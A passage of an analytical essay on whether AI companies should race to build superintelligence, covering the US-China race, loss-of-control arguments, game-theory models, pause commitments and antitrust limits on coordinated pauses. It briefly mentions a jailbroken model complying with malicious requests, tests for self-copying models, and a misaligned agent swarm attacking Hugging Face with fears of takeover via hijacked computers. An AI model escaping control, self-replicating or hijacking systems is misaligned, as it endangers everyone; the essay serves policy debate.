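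Anthropic also argues that a Chinese lead would be worse for the world. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and those people can refuse, but AI could replace them. The company adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

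Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from restrictions on them, though the test results came from the government. The results concern misuse, and they are good evidence that a terrorist would find the DeepSeek model more helpful, but they are little evidence of whether either country could control a superintelligence. If neither could, it would matter much less which country built one.

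### Is China racing?

China is competing. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors and is highly motivated to lead. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a roadmap to artificial superintelligence in September 2025. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. But Wu's roadmap is a company's plan, not a government programme, and China could want to stop another country from dominating without seeking to dominate itself.

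Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download. They also cited the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or known investments that it was racing to AGI. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

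Some of the 2025 evidence that China is not racing has weakened. By May 2026 Anthropic thought that Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models to themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. One would expect both changes if a race were starting, but neither proves that China is racing, since a company may close its models to make money and a government may fear for its secrets in ordinary competition.

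Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese companies have concentrated on making models efficient and cheap to run. They might care more about useful products than about superintelligence, or they might just be short of chips, which would force them to be efficient whatever they wanted to build. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

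The gap between American and Chinese models does not settle whether China is racing, either. In May 2026 Anthropic said the gap was "at least several months", and in September The Straits Times described Chinese open-weight models as nearly as powerful as American ones and far cheaper. China could be a few months behind because it is racing as hard as its chips allow, or because following is cheaper than leading. The gap does show that China could take the lead fairly soon if the United States stopped and China carried on.

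Chinese officials say they want cooperation, but they reacted angrily to Amodei's pacing proposal, calling it "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The German technology site The Decoder had made the same comparison to a Cold War playbook three months earlier, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, about an essay in which he called for an alliance of democracies behind export controls.

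China's reaction is weak evidence that it would refuse to slow down. Amodei had proposed a slowdown together with measures to keep China behind, and China could reject that package but still accept a slowdown that bound both sides equally. Bessent's claim that China won't pause is therefore a prediction, which the United States could test by offering to pause if China did. But Trump has ruled out slowing down.

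### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their work to argue that people who believe they are in a race come to see ethical precautions as impediments and have less reason to cooperate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a later argument that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction. According to that argument, the stronger versions of the story circulate almost entirely in the West, often among people who stand to gain from investment or looser rules, and the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

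American politicians in both parties use China as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples, including a Senate hearing at which Republican and Democratic senators spoke of beating China and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Talk of a race could also change what China does. If American leaders say that the winner will dominate the world, and act accordingly, Chinese leaders have reason to fear being dominated. They may also conclude that the United States would never agree to mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that China could then start to race because the United States had assumed that it would.

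Defenders of an American lead can reply that China has its own reasons to build AI. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its big industrial programmes for chips years before the United States restricted chip sales. AI is also valuable to China's economy and army, whatever Americans say about it. Even Bauschard, who criticises the race narrative, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

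This reply shows that American rhetoric did not create China's AI industry, but not that China would take extreme risks to reach superintelligence first, which is the decision American behaviour is most likely to influence. A government can also keep a lead without publicly calling the competition a fight for survival. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks that Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely. Softer language might not help much, though, because China can infer from the controls themselves that the United States means to keep it behind.

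## The case for refusing to build

The arguments for a careful company and for an American lead both assume that somebody will soon build superintelligence, and are about who that should be. People who would refuse to build it object on several grounds. Some think a careful builder would do no better than a careless one. Others doubt that anyone has to build it, or complain that each careful company so far has added another competitor to the race. Some also object on moral grounds that no company may risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. These objections challenge different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

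### If nobody can control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that it does not matter who builds superintelligence, because anyone who built it with present methods would lose control of it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. They reply to people who want the good guys to have the lead in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, on the book's website.

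Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line, so the systems are "grown not crafted", in the words of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, which interviewed Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares say this training does not produce AI that does what its operators intend. Scientists would normally solve such a problem by trial and error, but nobody gets a second try if a superintelligence escapes control. The two compare AI with the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which was well understood and had careful safety manuals that its operators neglected. AI engineers have no such manual, because nobody understands the systems well enough to write one. Good intentions do not help either, they argue, because an AI does not pick up its preferences from the people who happen to be near it.

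According to Steven Adler's review of the book, they believe that humanity could solve alignment with enough attempts, and they want people to build superintelligence eventually. If they are right about present methods, one company's withdrawal would only briefly delay human extinction, because its rivals would continue. Soares therefore argues for an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

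Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic respond that their more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. They also hope that powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe. But stronger models can do more damage when they go wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a single failure that nobody survives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

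A better reply is that even a slightly more careful builder is worth having when so much is at stake. Friends of Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, tell her that even if racing will probably kill everyone, who is in charge matters a great deal in the few cases where people survive.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reply is. Suppose superintelligence has a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone if a careless company builds it now, and a 90 per cent chance if a careful company does. After a long delay for research, the risk would be 30 per cent, whichever company builds it. If the chance of getting that delay is 20 per cent, the overall risk is 82 per cent with the careless company and 78 per cent with the careful one, so it does matter who builds. But suppose the careful company speeds up the race, or reassures politicians, and so cuts the chance of a delay to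 10 per cent. The overall risk is then 84 per cent, and the company would have done better to stay out. The less likely present methods are to prevent disaster, the more a careful company should care about its effect on the chance of a delay.

### Whether anyone has to build it

The dispute over inevitability is older than today's AI companies. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because these technologies might produce things that copy themselves and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up whole lines of research that were too dangerous. He accepted that compliance would be hard to verify.

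The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that broad bans would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it, while responsible scientists would lose the knowledge they needed to build defences. He developed this reply in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), adding that enforcing such a ban would take a totalitarian state. But he accepted narrower limits, for example on tiny machines that can reproduce by themselves in the natural world.

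Kurzweil argued that a ban, even one that legally applies to everyone, would leave the technology to the worst people, just as individual scientists' refusal to build it would.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people assume a technology is inevitable without checking what happened to other technologies. She lists valuable ones that people slowed or abandoned over safety or ethical concerns. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Almost nobody tries to clone people or edit their genes, even though a country that did so might gain an advantage, and this restraint did not require a treaty among the countries concerned. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt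 to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three cases that AI Impacts has studied more closely. One is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Korzekwa estimates that it could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research. Another is nuclear power, where safety rules made American plants about ten times more expensive to build. The last is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

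These cases show that people can turn down a great deal of value, but not how often they do, because the project looked for technologies that people had resisted. Most of the other entries in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, such as human genetic engineering, are only plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

Korzekwa's own main doubt is that no single company was giving up trillions, because cheap, clean power or a cooler planet benefits everybody a little. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. Before its share sale, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, according to Nolan.

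Strict rules did not drive the nuclear power industry underground, because nobody can hide a power station. This partly answers Kurzweil's objection. The objection is stronger for work that fits in a small laboratory, and Korzekwa's best example of secret defiance is the Soviet biological weapons programme. AI falls in between. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but Korzekwa points out that it may look much like a data centre updating a search engine. A few violations could also matter more for AI than for nuclear power. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. A ban that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power might therefore not be enough.

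All this makes Altman's claim that humanity could "almost definitely not" stop AI look too strong. Builders can still say that AI is more profitable than these technologies and much further along. That may well be true, but it only suggests that a delay would be less likely or shorter. Grace thinks people too often dismiss a delay as worthless because it cannot last forever.

Her cases are better evidence for collective restraint than for quitting alone. Regulators, voters and whole scientific communities held these technologies back, and one company declining to build a reactor would have changed little. But a prominent insider can influence a scientific community. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on geoengineering with a paper in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. A respected AI researcher who publicly refused to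 build dangerous AI might have a similar influence in discouraging others from building it.

### When racing makes no sense

Grace also doubts that the contest over AI is an arms race. In a simple arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

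She then changes the rules so that if either player builds, both lose everything. Nobody gains by building in this "suicide race", even if the other player is about to do it. In a third version, building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything. If the players survive, the rules of the arms race apply. The table gives one player's average result in each game.

| Game | Neither builds | Only I build | Only my rival builds | Both build |
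|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50 per cent chance of disaster | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

The third game is an assurance game. A player should build if the rival builds, because −6 is better than −10, but hold back if the rival holds back, because 0 is better than −1. With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and copy the rival if it is in between.

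Grace made these numbers up, and one of them makes building look better than it should. In her game, a player loses ten units if everyone dies, which is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse than losing, the lower threshold drops from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent. Hubinger thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is above 10 per cent. On these revised numbers, a company that shared his estimate should stop if its rivals stopped.

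The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent because, in this game, a second builder adds nothing to the danger the first has created. So a company in the game that is sure its rivals will build regardless does better by building too, unless disaster is nearly certain. This supports the builders only if their own work adds no danger.

A more detailed model of Grace's leads to a different conclusion. Each side divides its effort between safety and making AI more capable, and half of each side's safety work also protects the other. In her example, unaligned AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and would also make slightly worse use of a safe AGI. The careful side does best by spending everything on safety and giving up any chance of winning, though most people would probably expect it to race.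 It could win only by neglecting safety itself, whereas putting all its effort into safety makes the rival's AGI half safe.

That result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work. In Karnofsky's experience, most safety ideas fail until someone has tried them in a real product, so a group that stopped building might have less to pass on. Grace herself says the models probably aren't very good. She claims only that it is far from obvious whether a careful side should speed up or slow down, and the builders would have to do more than call the situation a race to show otherwise.

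### Each safer company added a competitor

DeepMind came before OpenAI and Anthropic, and its founders worried about safety too. Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis has said that as superintelligence gets closer, it might be best to stop improving the systems and analyse them in minute detail. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman, Musk and others started OpenAI the next year because they did not want Google to win, and in 2021 a group that had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders started Anthropic. Sutskever later left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence.

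All of these founders had reason to think they would be more careful than the existing companies. But the older companies did not go away, so DeepMind now competes with two rivals whose founders wanted to make AI safer. If Hassabis wanted to stop and analyse his systems today, he would have to let those rivals pull ahead. This history counts against the premise that joining adds less danger than it removes.

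The journalist Karen Hao gives evidence in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the newcomers made the race faster as well as more crowded. Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that it should enlarge its language model as fast as possible but delay its release. He wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand advanced chips, when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Google's researchers pressed for a similar effort, but its leaders agreed only after OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague project. Investors there began to fund giant models once ChatGPT showed that such models could make money.

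If Hao is right, OpenAI was not very replaceable in 2019. Somebody would probably have tried the same thing later, since Google had invented the type of model that OpenAI was enlarging and some Google researchers wanted to build bigger ones, but nobody can say how much later. OpenAI's founders believed that AI was coming anyway, and by acting on that belief they helped to make it come sooner.

OpenAI's founders can fairly reply that they feared Google would rule the world with AGI, and that a competitor makes this less likely even if it also makes a reckless race more likely. The history of the companies does not settle which danger is greater. Anthropic cannot use this reply as easily, because Google and OpenAI were already competing when it began. Its case depends much more on its influence over the other companies.

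Anthropic can also argue that closing now would not reverse what has already happened. Rivals would still know how to build large models, and Karnofsky thinks they would soon hire many of Anthropic's staff. That is a good reason to doubt that closing would undo the damage, but the founders of the next careful company can't use this argument, and they still have to explain why their company would be different.

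The critic Mikhail Samin thinks the damage continues. He says dozens of people who work on making Anthropic's models more capable would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. His number is hard to check, but if he is right, Anthropic's reputation brings people into the race who would otherwise stay out. Karnofsky counts the company's appeal to safety-minded recruits as an advantage because it pushes rivals to become more careful. But he leaves out the harm done when that appeal draws in a capabilities researcher who would not have joined a rival.

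### Gambling with other people's lives

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would stay in force until two conditions held:

1. There is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.
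2. There is strong public support for building it.

Under the second condition, even a company with good reason to think its system is safe would have to wait until the public agreed. This challenges the premise that taking part is morally permissible. Grace makes a similar point in response to people who call it disloyal to slow down friends in the AI industry. She argues that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful takes away nothing they were entitled to.

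The statement asks for a ban that applies to everyone, so someone can sign it without thinking that one company should stop alone. Carlsmith, for example, wants a global prohibition and works at Anthropic. But the argument from consent is harder to apply only to governments. If people have a right not to face a serious risk of death for someone else's project, a company that imposes that risk violates their right whether or not a ban exists.

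One reply is that refusing also harms people who were never asked, such as patients who may die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. This argument deserves weight if the risk of catastrophe is very small. It is much weaker at Hubinger's 10 per cent, because a catastrophe would kill those patients along with everyone else, and because less powerful AI could still help them while they waited.

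A stronger argument for building is that people already face the risk, and a careful company reduces it. Someone facing a 20 per cent chance of death would welcome anyone who could halve it. But this argument holds only if the company lowers the total risk, which is the point in dispute, and the company is judging its own case. It also has not asked anyone for their consent. Its leaders can guess that people would agree if they understood the choice, but most people would want a say before a company acted on that guess.

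A company could meet part of the objection by supporting a law that lets someone else decide, and Amodei and Altman moved in that direction in late 2026. Such a law would give Americans a say, but not people in India or Brazil, who would face the same danger. The statement is also a single sentence that does not define strong public support. These replies do not defeat the argument from consent, but its defenders still need to explain who must agree and how.

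### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic even though he accepted much of what the company says about itself. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, which he joined because of its reputation for safety. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, saying that neither company was "acting responsibly". The post had over 150 million views two days later, according to Forlini (2026).

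He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

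The Greek news site Reporter, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of work unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, but not fake. He also said the companies should not be making such a decision alone.

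He thought OpenAI's staff had not really grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff had, he thought, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He told Axios that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pressing ahead. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report that translates his posts, he wrote that anyone who enters this race should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.

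Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the risk at more than 10 per cent, although he also said that the company was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said that more senior employees were more worried. He wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks was speaking for himself, and Hubinger's figure is a personal guess. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. But both men know the company's safety work from the inside, and in describing it they conceded the first point that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on.

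Coxon and Hubinger disagree mainly about whether the risk of leaving AI to worse actors is a good enough reason to keep working on it, and less about how dangerous it is.

Karnofsky replied that leaving changes little. That is truer of Coxon's research than of Coxon's warning, which reached a huge audience and drew unusually frank statements from two people who had stayed. But Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated resignation or mass statement from frontier companies since 2023. The earlier ones did not stop the race, so a large audience may not be enough.

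Forlini complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do, but Coxon did have suggestions for people inside the industry. He urged researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

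## Promises to stop if others stop

Coxon urged his colleagues to call for different conditions, and many people in the AI companies have done so without leaving. They accept that a company may achieve little by stopping alone, because its rivals will carry on. But they deny that this entitles the company to go as fast as it can. It can say publicly what would make it stop, help build ways of checking that others have stopped, and in the meantime go no faster than competition forces it to.

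The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed a form of conditional restraint in 1949, a mutual pledge on the hydrogen bomb. Conditional restraint is also the best strategy in Grace's game with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, where each player should copy the other. But a conditional promise does not constrain a company if the condition can never be met. A company that offers to stop once every competitor in the world has stopped can expect to carry on indefinitely while looking responsible. The value of such a promise therefore depends on its exact terms and on whether the company tries to bring the condition about.

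### What a workable promise needs

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A company that promises to stop "if AI becomes dangerous" can always decide that AI is not yet dangerous. A better trigger is something outsiders can observe, such as a test result.

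Felstead describes such a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and find safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. A failed test triggers the pause, so no company has to wait for another to go first.

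Each company also has to know that the others have stopped, and it must lose something if it breaks its word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains 10 if everyone pauses as agreed and 15 if it secretly carries on while the others pause. If it would lose 20 by getting caught, it should keep its word as long as the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. If it would lose only 4, perhaps through bad publicity, better inspection would not deter it, because it would still gain 11 by cheating even if it were certain to be caught.

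### OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI made an early promise of this general kind in its 2018 Charter. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

Under its Charter, OpenAI would stop because a careful rival was about to build AGI, whether or not anyone else stopped. This follows from the worse-actor argument. If the reason to build AGI is to keep it from someone worse, that reason no longer applies when someone just as careful is about to build it. The condition is unusually concrete, but OpenAI would itself estimate the rival's chance of success and judge whether the rival was safety-conscious. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, and OpenAI still competes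 with it. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which gives it a reason to keep going whenever it is unclear whether the condition has been met.

The Charter was still online in June 2026, but Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is closer to conditional restraint, since everyone might have to wait, but it is a prediction, and he did not specify what would trigger such a period.

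OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, by contrast, allows for changes if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework is the company's policy for testing models for severe dangers and choosing safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

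This reasoning makes some sense when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each additional system that escapes its developers adds another danger.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made a more detailed promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards.

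The trigger was a set of tests. A model would reach level 3, for example, if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks designed to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test a model in training each time its effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, so that it would stop in time. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

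In 2023, Anthropic was already using the worse-actor argument to justify building frontier models, but it largely refused to use it to justify lower safety standards. It wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

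That changed in stages. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that under the second version of the policy Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Yet in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described its rules as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

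Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out how the company will respond to competitors, but the promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

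| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own safety measures match or exceed theirs |
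| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still has an appendix on competitors. The appendix contains no promise to delay when Anthropic is roughly level with its rivals and one of them is careless. Anthropic is likely to be in this position, because the leading American companies are so close together and a single reckless competitor would release it from the second promise.

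Anthropic now also has a procedure for using the worse-actor argument. If it wants to go ahead partly because other companies' models already make the world dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain what good its own progress does. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and a trust that can appoint some of the directors must approve the decision. This is more open than using the argument quietly, but the company now allows, under set conditions, an excuse it used to mostly rule out.

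### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It writes that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

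Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared before the results came in. Governments had also moved slowly. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since researchers at RAND, a think tank, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

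These reasons support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests or to set a rule for handling unclear results, and an impossible security standard is a reason to change the standard. Only the argument about competition supports making the promise to pause depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very burdensome response. The change still worried them at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. Other companies had copied Anthropic's policy and might now weaken their own. Some people also lost trust in the company, which had let them believe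 the commitment was binding despite its escape clause. Williams and Freund also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic's own logic requires it to push harder for regulation.

They ended up more favourable, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and would publish regular reports on the risks of its models. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep. That is a fair defence of dropping an empty promise, but a rival deciding whether to slow down now has less reason to expect Anthropic to do the same.

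### From a pause to pacing

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic made a broader conditional promise. If there were a way to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had slowed down or paused, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" too. It wanted assurance that nobody could use a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret", as quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. This promise covers the case that the policy's appendix leaves out, because a careless rival could meet its condition by verifiably stopping. The means of verifying a slowdown or pause did not exist, so Anthropic also promised to help build them.

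On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years.

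The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September Amodei set out three steps towards pacing, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

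1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without them, no company could safely rely on another's promise to slow down, though their presence doesn't itself slow anything down. The second step needs other companies to agree and faces legal obstacles. The third depends on governments that do not trust each other,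 and Amodei warns that verifying compliance would be hard.

This proposal and the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment came less than seven months apart. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting more caution. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

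He did not regret opposing a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He argues that nobody could have used the extra time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or carry out serious cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Researchers can learn much more about what goes wrong from today's models.

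This argument is reasonable for laboratory research. But governments and companies also needed time to work out how to verify a slowdown and make it lawful, and in 2026 they were still asking for tools to do both. Much of that work did not require powerful models.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its purpose. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause looks like this kind of agreement, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

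The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Companies might instead sign separate contracts with one auditor, who would run the tests and tell them when to stop. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The features that make a promise credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

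A safety defence might not protect AI companies. An association of engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. AI companies could argue that their case is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not their customers. They might win, but only after years in court under the threat of paying three times any damage they had caused.

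Felstead suggests that US regulators issue guidance on when they would tolerate a pause, and argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that antitrust policy can allow safety cooperation without abandoning its core principles. A law that required every developer to stop at a stated level of danger would raise less of an antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. In November, Amodei wanted the US government to have the power to halt dangerous models, which would avoid much of the problem in the same way.

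### Motives and enforcement

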